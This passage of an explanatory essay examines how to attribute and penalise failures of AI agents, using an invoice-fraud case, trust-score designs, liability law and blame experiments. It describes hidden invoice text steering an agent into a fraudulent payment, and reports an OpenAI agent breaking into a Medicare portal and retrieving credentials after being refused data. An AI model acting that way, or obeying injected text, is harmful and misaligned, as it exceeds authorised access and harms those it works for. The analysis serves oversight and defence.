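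At 53.5 percent accuracy, nearly half of all automatic debits would go to the wrong agent. Suppose Reader causes every failure in a team of three, and the method's mistakes are split evenly between the other two. After five failures at 10 points each, Reader would have lost 26.75 points on average and each innocent agent about 11.6. Reader's score would be about 23 and the others' about 38, all within KYA's risky band. Reader would correctly have the lowest score, but a company that acted on the bands would also restrict two agents that had done nothing wrong.

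Lowering a score only when two attribution methods agree would help somewhat. Under the same assumptions, and if their errors were independent, the two methods would agree in 39 percent of cases and be right in 73 percent of those. Their errors are unlikely to be independent, because both methods use the same transcript, and a misleading entry would tend to cause the same error in both. Repeating the measurement would not correct such errors, so an agent that the methods regularly misidentify as responsible would keep losing points.

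The benchmark's definition of a correct answer, the earliest decisive step, is also a choice. That definition would attribute the €8,400 to Reader's extraction rather than to Ledger's missing check, although the check may be easier to fix. A method could therefore score perfectly on Who&When and still be a poor guide to whose conduct should change. The failures in the benchmark were also mostly wrong answers to tasks, so a method's accuracy on them may not carry over to fraud, where someone has tried to mislead both the agent and the investigator.

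These results justify using automated attribution to suggest where an investigator should look first, but not to make a permanent debit without a person's review. Elsewhere in KYA, Quadri lets the software propose a change to its risk weights after an incident but requires a person to approve it, because one false alarm could otherwise distort the scoring unnoticed. A person should also check any debit based on an uncertain attribution.

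### Debits that can be reversed

An employer often has to react before an investigation is complete. It could record a *provisional debit*, which counts immediately and which the auditor later confirms, cancels or moves to another party. The entry would name the event, the party, the relation the auditor has found so far and the evidence for it.

In Dana's case, the bank's log alone would not support even a provisional debit against her, because it shows only that the payment used her authority. The employer could mark the event as unresolved for Dana, Ledger and Reader. Once it found the hidden text and the agents' transcripts, it could provisionally take 5 points each from Ledger and Reader. It could then run Reader on the same invoice with the hidden text removed. If Reader still returned the wrong number, the auditor would have to withdraw the finding that the text caused the error and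 look for a fault in Reader itself.

Cancelling a debit by adding the points back can leave an agent with too high a score. Suppose Ledger's score falls from 50 to 40, and scores recover half their distance to 50 every 30 days. After 30 days Ledger has 45. If the employer then returns the full 10 points, Ledger has 55, but it would have had 50 without the debit. The limits of the scale cause a similar error. An agent with 5 points that receives a 10-point debit stops at 0, and returning 10 points would leave it with 10 instead of 5.

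The reliable method is to keep the list of events and recalculate the score without the cancelled event. Ledger's score then returns to exactly 50. The recalculation must also reverse any effects on other parties, such as the 7.5 points that Microsoft's toolkit deducted from a neighbour, or a premium that an orchestrator paid because of its sub-agent's record.

Auditors also need the cancelled entry to remain visible, since it explains why the employer treated Ledger as it did before the correction. The correction should therefore be a new entry that refers to the old one. KYA already handles agents' definitions this way. When an administrator restores an earlier version, the software adds a copy of it with a note and keeps the existing history. Microsoft's audit service can record the old score, the new score and the reason for each change, which would help an auditor find the debits that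 depend on a withdrawn finding. Neither Quadri nor Microsoft's tutorial explains how to reverse a debit.

Provisional debits need a review deadline, because a debit that nobody reviews becomes a permanent penalty based on the weakest evidence the auditor ever had. If debits instead expired automatically, the party responsible for a complicated failure could escape the penalty because the debit expired before the investigation ended. A reasonable compromise is to notify the owner of the affected agent, allow a fixed period for objections and require a named reviewer to confirm or cancel the debit at the end. Recalculation can restore the score, but not the work that an agent or a person lost while the score was too low.

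## What a score may decide, within one organisation and between two

Dana's employer has lowered Ledger's and Reader's scores and must now decide what the lower scores will change. It could show the scores to a manager and leave the agents' permissions alone, or let software refuse Ledger's next payment because of them. If Ledger presents a score to the bank, the bank has a harder decision, because it did not calculate the score and cannot see the events behind it.

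### Four tiers of autonomy

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a design in which agents gain permissions through good results and lose them when their results worsen. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, sells the components of the design it recommends, and it reports no measurements of whether the design prevents harm.

The software scores each agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25 percent of the score, safety, consistency and compliance for 20 percent each, and efficiency for 15 percent. The score then places the agent in one of four tiers:

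| Tier | Score range | Score needed to move up into it | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, probation | 0 to 40 | None, every new agent starts here | Read and list only |
| T2, supervised | 41 to 70 | 46 | Can also write. A person approves high-risk actions. |
| T3, trusted | 71 to 90 | 76 | Can execute and modify. Software flags anomalies for review. |
| T4, autonomous | 91 to 100 | 96 | Full access, with an audit only afterwards |

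An agent moves to a higher tier only if its score stays high enough for the whole 50-action window. It moves down immediately if its score falls below the tier's range, if the software detects a prompt injection, or if its safety score drops below a separate minimum. Without that minimum, an agent with no points for safety could still reach T3. AWS does not state the minimum.

A gateway outside the agent's process enforces the tier. It checks every tool call against the company's policies and blocks the call if any policy prohibits it, even if others permit it. An injected instruction can therefore change the agent's requests without changing which calls the gateway allows. When someone edits the agent's prompt or tools, the new version must pass a set of tests before release, and it fails if it makes even one unauthorised tool call in an adversarial test.

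When agents delegate, the lowest tier in the chain applies, much like Microsoft's cap on a sub-agent's trust. This rule would not have stopped the €8,400 payment, because Ledger submitted the batch itself and Reader's tier did not count.

The results of each action and people's decisions both feed back into the score. If operators reject 30 percent of an agent's proposals, its safety score cannot exceed 70, but if an operator never rejects anything, the score has no cap. Dana's 12-second approval of 40 payments would therefore have helped Ledger earn more freedom.

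Fifty actions also provide little evidence about rare errors. An agent that misdirected one payment in 50 would have a 36 percent chance of making 50 payments without a mistake. T1 allows only reading, so a new agent earns permission to write through its record of reading. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) avoids this by attaching trust to each skill instead of to the agent. Ledger could then read invoices freely while a person approved every payment it drafted. Some actions, such as large refunds, would stay under human control however well the agent performed on other tasks.

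### Whether software should act on past conduct

KYA's real-time gates add misconduct to an agent's misbehaviour score but do not use that score to allow or block actions. Quadri wants to prevent a feedback loop in which earlier misconduct blocks later legitimate acts. The gates do take an agent's configuration into account. By default, an agent with a critical static risk score needs a person's review when it first tries to change something. Operators can see past conduct on a dashboard and restrict the agent themselves.

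*AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) makes the opposite choice. It issues a short-lived permission for each tool call that meets seven conditions, including a minimum trust score. In its sample banking policy, an agent needs a score of at least 0.8 out of 1 to send money, and 0.8 is also the default starting score. Each refused request multiplies the score by 0.7, so one refusal lowers a new agent's score to 0.56, which is too low to send money. Each normal action then raises the score by 1 percent of its distance from 1, so the agent needs 79 normal actions to get back to 0.8.

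This is useful against an agent that someone has taken over and is using to probe for weaknesses. After three refusals in a row, the score is 0.27 and the system withdraws all the agent's permissions. But one false alarm could have the same effect. Suppose the gate wrongly refuses one of Ledger's payments and Ledger's score falls to 0.56. The gate then refuses the next payment too, because the score is below the required 0.8. Suresh and Gao count a refusal at any stage as another anomaly, so this second refusal lowers the score to 0.39, and the refusal of one more legitimate payment lowers it to 0.27.

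Quadri warns about this feedback loop. A designer could prevent it by not counting refusals caused by the low score towards the score. Suresh and Gao tried 23 combinations of settings, and the system isolated the agent after one to ten anomalies, depending on the settings. Each trial included one legitimate request, which still succeeded, but one request does not test for this kind of loop.

KYA's choice not to block calls based on trust scores makes more sense when attribution is as unreliable as it was on the Who&When benchmark, because a gate that used those scores would often restrict agents that weren't at fault. The drawback is that an agent that leaked data an hour ago can keep making permitted calls until an operator steps in.

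*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes that a low score may reduce an agent's freedom, but a high score may never replace a required check. Zabolotnii used 174 invented cases involving a coding agent to compare mandatory checks with a scoring rule, which added up weighted warning signs and refused an action when the total reached a threshold. With the example weights and threshold, the scoring rule let through 56 of the 63 cases it should have blocked.

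This result depends heavily on the settings. Suppose three warning signs have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the rule refuses an action when the total reaches 0.6. No single sign can then stop an action. If the threshold is 0.2, any one of them can, and the score rule works like a set of mandatory checks. When Zabolotnii tuned the threshold with hindsight, the score rule and the mandatory checks agreed on every case.

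Neither rule can respond to a danger that no detector checks for. Another company's model wrote a further set of cases without seeing the checks, and both rules let through 35 of the 79 faults. Dana's employer had the same problem because nothing compared the new account number with the old one.

Suresh and Gao's system has a check that could have filled the gap. It refuses a payment if the payee's details come only from untrusted text. The employer could mark invoices as untrusted and its own supplier register as trusted. The check would then allow payments to the 39 account numbers that appear in both and refuse the payment to the stranger's, whatever Ledger's trust score. Without a register, it would refuse all 40. The system as a whole reduced successful attacks to zero with GPT-5.4 on two public benchmarks, although Suresh and Gao ran each test only once.

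### Checking rules and estimating intent

The payee check enforces a rule, and an auditor can confirm afterwards whether the payment followed it. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) argues that intent can't be checked in the same way. Software can estimate beforehand whether Dana wants a payment, but nobody can confirm afterwards that the estimate was right, because nobody can observe what was in her mind.

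Bhatia and Neuman therefore object to calling intent "verified". Their example is Verifiable Intent, a standard that Mastercard and Google released in early 2026. It cryptographically ties an agent's purchase to limits such as an amount, a merchant and a time window. They consider the engineering sound but the name misleading, because a purchase can respect every limit and still not be what the buyer wanted. They recommend reporting two separate results: a pass or fail for the rules, and an estimate of intent that is labelled as uncertain.

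Software still has to turn that estimate into a decision to act, ask or stop. Bhatia and Neuman identify three problems with the threshold:

- Riskier actions should require more confidence, but designers have no settled way to measure the risk.
- Designers cannot tune the threshold against users' true intentions. They use complaints and approval rates instead, which show what users tolerate.
- A strict threshold produces so many requests for confirmation that people learn to approve them unread.

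The second point does not hold in every case. Dana can say she did not want to pay a stranger, the supplier can confirm its real account, and nobody would seriously doubt the answer. A company could tune a threshold on clear cases like this, although it would miss errors that nobody noticed. The argument is stronger when the instruction is vague. If Dana says "deal with the overdue bills" and Ledger pays one that she might have disputed, her later view of what she meant may depend on how the payment turned out.

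### Tying the threshold to reversibility

Bhatia and Neuman would make reversibility the main measure of risk, because it determines whether a mistake can be remedied. They would require more confidence about intent for actions that are harder to undo.

*Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) uses reversibility as one of five terms in a risk score, alongside the number of systems affected, the extra privileges needed, the sensitivity of the data and the uncertainty of the evidence. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) requires a person to approve every irreversible call that an agent makes while using an unverified skill, and sends reversible calls through a buffer.

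A simple calculation shows why reversibility is not enough by itself. Let p be the estimated probability that Dana wants a payment, L the amount that nobody could recover if she does not, and c the cost of asking. Asking is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose phoning the supplier costs €5 of staff time. For an irreversible payment of €8,400, Ledger should call unless p is above 99.94 percent. For an irreversible payment of €4, it should never call, because the call would cost more than the payment. If the employer expected to recover nine-tenths of the €8,400, the threshold would fall to 99.4 percent. The threshold therefore depends on the size of the loss as well as on whether anyone can undo the payment.

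A threshold of 99.94 percent would be hard to use. To be 95 percent sure that the estimates met it, the employer would need about 5,000 payments in a row without an error, which is two and a half years of Dana's invoices. The estimate for the fraudulent payment would probably have been high anyway, because Dana had asked Ledger to pay the invoices and the account number came from one of them.

If Ledger asked about every irreversible payment, Dana would receive about 2,000 requests a year and might stop reading them. Reversibility is more useful for deciding where the employer needs a strict rule, such as holding any payment to a changed account until someone has phoned the supplier. That rule would require only about ten calls a year. Delaying the payment without calling would probably not have saved the €8,400, since the supplier had no reason to complain until its payment was overdue.

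### Sending a score to another organisation

Ledger's work crosses into another organisation when it submits a payment to the bank. A delegation token can carry the limits on Ledger's authority across that boundary. Bhatia and Neuman argue that an estimate of intent does not transfer in the same way. The token can include the number, but not the conversation and reasoning that produced it.

Suppose Ledger tells the bank that it is 95 percent confident that Dana wants the €8,400 payment. The bank has three options:

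- It can believe the number, and so accept a judgement that someone else made by different standards.
- It can make the judgement again from scratch, which is expensive and often impossible without Dana's original instructions.
- It can demand the evidence, which may require the employer to hand over private conversations.

Bhatia and Neuman conclude that a bare score is worse than none if the receiver naively trusts it. A bank that gave the score little weight would lose little. But if the bank normally delayed first payments to unfamiliar accounts, and waived the delay when a sender reported more than 90 percent confidence, the stranger would receive the money sooner because of the score. Without a score, the bank would know that it had to judge for itself.

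They also conjecture that organisations may never be able to transfer such a judgement without its underlying data, though they leave open whether a cryptographic summary of the evidence could work. In many cases, a single fact would be enough. A signed statement that the employer had phoned the supplier to confirm this account number would reveal little about Dana and help the bank more than a confidence of 95 percent.

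### Credit bureaus for agents

Banks already rely on scores from other organisations when they lend to strangers. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) applies the same idea to agents. AGTP is a proposed communication protocol for agents. Hood, who works for the company Nomotic, published the specification in June as a work-in-progress draft, and it is not an adopted standard.

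Under the draft, "trust providers" would collect evidence about agents in shared formats, calculate scores by their own methods, and sign and date the results. Scores run from 0 to 1, and new agents should start between 0.4 and 0.6. Before using a score, the receiver must check its signature and date, and must recognise the provider. Hood invites credit bureaus such as Experian and Equifax to become providers.

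These checks protect against forged and outdated scores, but the bank still cannot tell what a score means. Hood leaves the calculation to each provider and the decision to each receiver, so 0.78 from one provider could describe a safer agent than 0.85 from another. In the draft's example, an agent scores 0.95, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.85 on four dimensions. These average 0.825, but the overall score is given as 0.78 without explanation. Hood recommends that providers publish a description of their methods. He also warns that a score based mainly on a provider's own policies shows only whether that provider trusts the agent.

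A score's date can also be misleading. Hood recommends that a score be at most 30 seconds old when an agent makes a payment, but lets providers refresh scores every five minutes. On that schedule, a score would be recent enough for a payment only a tenth of the time. More importantly, the date shows when the provider calculated the score, not how complete the evidence was. Until the supplier complained, the €8,400 payment would have counted as a success even in a score that was one second old.

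Credit scores work between strangers because of several conditions that agents do not yet meet:

| Condition for credit scores | Situation for agents |
|---|---|
| A borrower keeps the same identity for years. | Partly met. Hood gives each agent a lasting identifier, but its model and instructions can change. |
| Lenders largely agree on what a missed payment is. | Mostly unmet. Hood's evidence includes attempts to exceed permitted limits, which depend on how strict each company's limits are. |
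| Many independent lenders report what happened. | Unmet. Hood reserves a place for reports from other agents but does not specify how to collect them. |
| Lenders can compare scores with later defaults. | Unmet. No such comparison appears to exist for agents yet. |
| Borrowers can dispute errors. | Unmet. Hood mentions the bureaus' dispute procedures but does not define one for agents. |

The third condition may be the hardest to meet, given how many apparently fake reviewers Xiong and colleagues found on blockchain registries.

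Agents might meet these conditions sooner in a narrow field. Banks could agree on a definition of a misdirected payment, for example, and report how many each agent makes per 10,000 payments. A provider could then estimate how often Ledger misdirects payments. The provider still could not tell the bank whether Dana wanted this particular payment, which is the kind of judgement Bhatia and Neuman's conjecture is about. A credit score predicts whether a borrower will repay, not whether the borrower meant to take out a particular loan. The comparison with credit bureaus therefore supports sharing an agent's long-term record but does not answer the conjecture.

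### The cost of a correct refusal

A bank that cannot assess a score can refuse the payment, but refusing can also do harm. Bhatia and Neuman illustrate this with an invented case. A user asks an assistant agent to secure a rental flat, and permits it to pay a holding deposit and send the necessary documents. The assistant pays, then passes the paperwork to the letting agency's agent, which demands the user's complete bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor detects that this demand exceeds the user's permission and stops the process, but the user loses the deposit if the application fails.

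The monitor has protected the user's data, but the deposit is gone, the application is incomplete, and the user has only an error message. A person dealing with the agency could have negotiated, or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy.

Bhatia and Neuman propose building recovery into the authorisation. Whenever a system grants a permission with real-world effects, it would attach a *compensating action*, such as cancelling a pending charge. Database engineers have paired steps with remedies in this way since the 1980s, and some agent systems include the remedies in their plan for a task. But the letting agency's agent receives only the token, not the user's plan, so the token would have to carry the remedy.

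No compensating action can return a forfeited deposit. Bhatia and Neuman would therefore have the system ask the user before an irreversible loss, with a short summary of what it has completed, what it has undone, what is still pending and what cannot be reversed. The user could then choose between losing the deposit and sharing the data. This is a better use of a person's attention than routine confirmations, but the user may be asleep when the decision is due. It is also unclear which organisation would be legally responsible for carrying out the remedy.

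In Dana's case, the employer could limit the disruption from a refusal by applying it only to the suspect payment. Holding the €8,400 would have delayed one payment, while stopping the whole batch because of one account number would have made 39 genuine suppliers wait for their money. A token could also let Ledger ask the bank to recall a payment, but this would help only while the money was still in the stranger's account.

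Bhatia and Neuman suspect that developers will accept weaker estimates of intent if mistakes are easy to undo, though they have not measured this effect in agent systems. They propose that each recovery should permanently lower the reputation of the upstream agent that began the failed task. In the rental case, that could be the user's assistant, which did nothing wrong, so someone would have to attribute the failure before changing any score. Bhatia and Neuman cite aviation's records of near misses as a model, but many of those programmes protect the people who report. The comparison therefore supports keeping a permanent record more than it supports imposing an automatic penalty.

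## From attribution to accountability

Holding a party accountable for an action means making it answer for that action. Dana's employer can lower Reader's trust score, but it cannot recover €8,400 from Reader, which owns nothing and has no legal personality. The employer has to find a person or organisation that should answer, and be able to justify the choice.

### The argument for dynamic attribution

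The case for judging each action separately has four steps:

1. Holding a party accountable for an action requires evidence that the party stands in the right relation to it.
2. When agents act for people, the party in that relation changes from one action to the next.
3. A fixed rule such as "always the account holder" therefore assigns some actions to the wrong party.
4. So auditors should attribute each action separately and revise the finding when new evidence arrives.

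He and colleagues defend a version of the first step. They compare four bases for accountability: watching what agents do, publishing their reputations, blocking harmful actions in advance, and tracing a harmful action to a specific legal person. They argue that only the last gives a victim a legal remedy. Even with a complete recording of what an anonymous agent did, the victim has no one to sue, and damaging the agent's reputation does not repay the loss. An insurance fund could still compensate the victim without identifying anyone, so the step holds for accountability but not for compensation.

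The right relation is harder to define. Mo and colleagues distinguish attribution by role from attribution by causality. Under a role-based model, a company decides in advance who answers for each kind of task. Under a causality-based model, attribution depends on what a party controlled and knew, judged by one of two standards. The first requires a free choice and actual knowledge of the facts. The second requires only that the party caused the damage and should have avoided a consequence it could reasonably foresee. The fraudster meets the first standard, but Dana does not because she never knew that an account number had changed. Whether she meets the second depends on what her employer could expect her to notice.

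This distinction shows where the argument is weak. If a role is enough, the first step is true, but the third no longer follows, because a rule that assigns every loss to the account holder cannot pick the wrong account holder. The third step holds only for rules meant to identify who directed or caused an action.

The second step is also too broad. In Dana's batch, the fraudster directed one payment and genuine suppliers provided the details for the other 39, but the login, the agent and the company policy were the same for all 40. No study appears to have measured how often the responsible party changes in ordinary use.

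Separate findings could be wrong more often than a fixed rule. Suppose Reader causes 80 percent of an employer's misdirected payments. Always blaming Reader would then be right 80 percent of the time, while the best automated method on the Who&When benchmark was right about half the time. The fourth step therefore requires an investigation that is more accurate than the rule it replaces. Still, the fixed rule's mistakes always fall on the same party, and new evidence cannot correct them.

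### The case for strict liability

Under *strict liability*, a party pays for a harm even if it took reasonable care. Legislators could impose it on an agent's user, on the company that deploys the agent or on its developer. The rule is cheap to apply because nobody has to reconstruct what the agent read. If that investigation costs €3,000, it may be worthwhile after a loss of €8,400 but not after a loss of €40. Strict liability is also predictable, so an insurer can price it.

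Strict liability may also give better incentives. Steven Shavell, an economist of law, argued in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that a party that pays for every harm it causes has reason both to take care and to limit how often it does something risky. Under a negligence rule, a careful party pays nothing, however often it takes the risk. A strictly liable developer would also gain little by keeping poor logs, since a victim would not have to prove carelessness from them.

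These benefits depend on who is liable. Dana cannot inspect Reader, so making her liable would mainly discourage her from using it. Her employer can phone suppliers and redesign the approval screen. Reader's developer can make Reader harder to mislead for every customer at once. A legislator could set a few rules for different kinds of loss without needing a finding for each action.

The main reply is that the party that pays first often wants to recover the money from another party, and the right to do so is called *recourse*. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes software manufacturers strictly liable for certain harms to individuals and lets a company that has paid recover from others that are also liable. The directive would not help Dana's employer, because it protects people rather than companies and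 does not cover purely financial losses.

If Ledger's developer refunded the €8,400 anyway and then claimed it from the company that supplies Reader, the developer would have to show that Reader returned the false number. The supplier would reply that Ledger should have compared the number with earlier ones. Under strict liability, the two companies would still have this dispute, but the victim would be spared it. That is a gain, because the companies hold the records and can better afford to argue.

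If the companies agreed in advance to split every loss, say 60 to 40, they would avoid the dispute, but Reader's supplier would pay the same share whether Reader caused every failure or none, so it would have less reason to improve Reader. The employer also can't use a payment rule to determine what to repair or whether Dana deserves a warning. Strict liability is therefore a good way to decide who compensates the victim first, while dynamic attribution matters for recourse, repair and discipline.

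### How people divide blame between a human and an AI

Managers, judges and jurors bring their own intuitions to these decisions. María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado tested such intuitions in five online experiments, reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. Participants from the UK and the US read a short story in which a human and an AI system contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also judged how likely the loss would have been without that party.

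In the first experiment, 50 participants read about an AI that chose to hack accounts after a user told it to make money. The average causality rating was 80.4 for the AI and 42.2 for the user. The average blame rating was 78.4 for the AI and 45 for the user.

The second experiment varied how much the AI decided, with a separate group of just over 50 people for each version. When the user specified both the goal and the hacking, participants blamed the user more than the AI (86.7 to 47.4). When the user set only the goal, they blamed the AI more (73.7 to 49.7). The result hardly changed when the AI also chose the goal, which suggests that who chose the illegal means mattered most.

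The third experiment swapped the roles, so an AI instructed a human. The table compares a human and an AI in the same role.

| Instruction | Role | Causality: human | Causality: AI | Blame: human | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and means | Gives the instruction | 82.0 | 56.3 | 86.8 | 57.3 |
| Goal and means | Carries it out | 84.4 | 62.2 | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Goal only | Gives the instruction | 50.9 | 27.4 | 49.7 | 25.9 |
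| Goal only | Carries it out | 92.7 | 79.5 | 93.9 | 73.8 |

The human received the higher rating in every row. When the instruction specified the means, participants also blamed the human more than the AI in the same story, regardless of which one gave the order. When it specified only the goal, they put more blame on whichever one did the hacking. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as less free to refuse.

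The last two experiments, with about 160 participants each, changed who else appeared in the story. Adding a developer who had skipped safety tests lowered the user's ratings but left the AI's largely unchanged. Splitting the AI into a language model and a tool that acted on its output also lowered the user's ratings. When the user gave only a goal, their causality rating fell from 50.9 to 25.0, although they had done the same thing in both versions.

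An audit report could have a similar effect. If it describes Ledger and Reader separately, people may blame Dana less than if it refers to "the AI system". The auditor should therefore describe the parties in the same detail in every case, especially when comparing one employee with another.

The experiments do not predict how people would judge Dana, because the facts in every story were certain and no story included hidden text or an approval click. The paper also contains some reporting errors. For example, the groups in the second experiment add up to 162 people, although the researchers recruited 159. The ratings show how people assign blame, which may differ from how they should.

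### The approver who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes a related danger, that a person can take the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking and relied on a safety driver to intervene. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, because she had been looking away from the road. But her presence also gave prosecutors a familiar kind of defendant, while no single person had made the design decisions.

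Dana's approval could likewise let the company point to human control without making the payments any safer. She released 40 payments in 12 seconds. If checking one account number against the supplier register takes 30 seconds, checking all 40 takes 20 minutes, and she would have had to find the numbers somewhere other than the approval screen. If her employer expects the batch to go out within a minute, it has not given her the job of checking it.

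The employer can test whether the approval step works by adding a harmless false payment to several clerks' batches and counting how many clerks stop it. If nine out of ten release it, Dana did what people normally do with this screen, and the design needs to change. She has more to explain if nine out of ten stop it. She might also bear more responsibility if she had asked for the one-click screen to save time.

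### When an agent's act binds its user

American law does not treat Ledger as a legal agent. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the case law, describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A court therefore cannot simply apply the rules for a human agent who exceeds his authority, because those rules assume the agent is a person who can consent to the role and owe duties.

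Statutes on electronic contracts partly address who is accountable for an agent's actions. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The Act attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and lets a party prove this in any way, including by showing how well a security procedure worked. The federal E-SIGN Act upholds contracts made through electronic agents as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Neither statute has a rule for attributing an action when an outsider's text has steered the agent.

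The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law comes closer in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024). Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes a program's action to the person who uses the program for that purpose. But the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. A seller whose website tricked Ledger into ordering 400 chairs could not hold Dana's employer to the order. The model law has force only in countries that enact it.

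Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, when a user denies having authorised a payment, the bank's record of a login or other use of the payment instrument does not necessarily prove by itself that the user authorised the payment or was grossly negligent. Banks and business customers can agree to drop this protection, so Dana's employer may not have it.

Courts have begun to decide similar disputes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own statements, and ordered the airline to compensate a customer the chatbot had misinformed about a fare.

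*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerned an agent working for the customer instead of the company. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, can log in to a person's Amazon account and shop there. In March 2026, a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction after finding strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. The judge treated the access as Perplexity's and not only the customer's. Perplexity appealed the preliminary ruling, which did not address who is responsible for a mistaken purchase.

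### Logs and oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logging and human oversight similar to what an auditor of Ledger would want, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Such a system must record events automatically, and the organisation using it must generally keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, avoid over-relying on it, override its output and stop it. The organisation using it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A clerk who releases 40 payments from a screen that doesn't show account numbers would be unlikely to meet that standard.

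These duties have not started. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Paying suppliers' invoices is not on that list, so the duties would probably not apply to Ledger even then. Dana's employer would have to adopt them voluntarily or require them by contract.

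### An AI agent in a Spanish breach report

On 14 September 2026, Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, said an organisation had notified it of a data breach in which an AI agent carried out the attack. The Straits Times' *Spanish data watchdog publicises first AI agent-linked data breach report* says the agent logged in to the organisation's system, searched for weaknesses without further direction, then altered personal data and viewed invoices. The AEPD did not name the organisation or the language model behind the agent, and was still reviewing the claims.

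*Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (Markovic, 2026) describes a breach that an AI agent carried out, but the AEPD's account suggests that a person directed it. The AEPD alleges that a third party used the agent with limited human intervention. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack*, the AEPD called the agent "an instrument", which implies a human attacker. IT Masters Mag's *AEPD confirma el primer ciberataque con AI en España* also reports that an individual deployed the agent. The AEPD cautioned that the use of a particular model did not mean that the model or its provider's systems were compromised. A rule that always held the model's developer responsible would assign responsibility without identifying the attacker.

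One kind of accountability does not depend on identifying the attacker. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that controls personal data must normally report a risky breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, whoever caused it. The organisation may also be held responsible for weak security. This is attribution by role, which works well here because the duty to report starts before anyone can know who the attacker was.

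AEPD's *Inteligencia artificial agéntica desde la perspectiva de protección de datos* (2026) had already given advice to organisations that use agents themselves. Letslaw's *AEPD Guidance on the Use of Agentic AI*, a law firm summary, says these organisations must document how much autonomy an agent has. It also mentions a "rule of 2", which warns against combining uncontrolled input, sensitive data and automatic action in one agent. Ledger combines all three, since it works from strangers' invoices, has access to a bank account and submits payments.

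The same guidance calls for limits on what agents' logs contain and how long organisations keep them. But the auditor wants complete records. Dana's employer could keep account numbers, approvals and hand-offs for as long as a payment dispute is likely, and delete the rest of each conversation sooner.

### OpenAI's agent in a Medicare portal

In the Australian case, the agent's operator was known and did not intend to attack anyone. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental internal model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the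 national health insurance scheme.

Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that the agent chose to "scale the fence" after the portal refused it certain information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records.

OpenAI set the agent's goal, the agent chose the means and carried out the intrusion, and nobody had authorised the access. A rule that always attributes actions to the account holder would identify no one, because the agent got in without an account. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admitted that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation and apologised. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not intended the intrusion, but the company still accepted responsibility.

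OpenAI would not be culpable under Mo and colleagues' first standard, since there is no sign that it knew what the agent was doing. The negligence standard fits better. The model had live internet access and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. An investigator would have to judge OpenAI by what it could foresee in June, before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

The accounts of what happened also changed within weeks:

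| Question | Earlier account | Later account |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model obtain credentials from the Medicare portal? | OpenAI's e-mail of 10 September: no evidence that it had | OpenAI's statement of 28 September: it retrieved credentials |
| Did OpenAI's agents misuse other government sites? | Marles: the contacts appeared normal and involved only public information | OpenAI's statement: agents used an exposed access key at a Victorian health agency, and it was unclear whether the information should have been accessible |
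| How many government websites were involved? | OpenAI's statement: four | Hearing of 6 October: at least five |

An assessment that became final on 10 September would have left out the stolen credentials, which is good evidence for keeping findings open to revision. The case also shows the drawback of waiting for complete findings. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, but the company did not contact the government for another four weeks. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the hearing the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He had since concluded that it was better to share partial information, a lesson also reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*.

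Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's e-mail. If a developer pays only for the incidents it reports, strict liability rewards silence whenever the victim cannot discover the harm alone. Supporters of strict liability should address this weakness. A duty to report, with a penalty for concealment, would reduce it. The Australian government was considering such a duty, and both OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome one. The government was also considering whether the intrusion broke Australian law.

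### Trust scores for people

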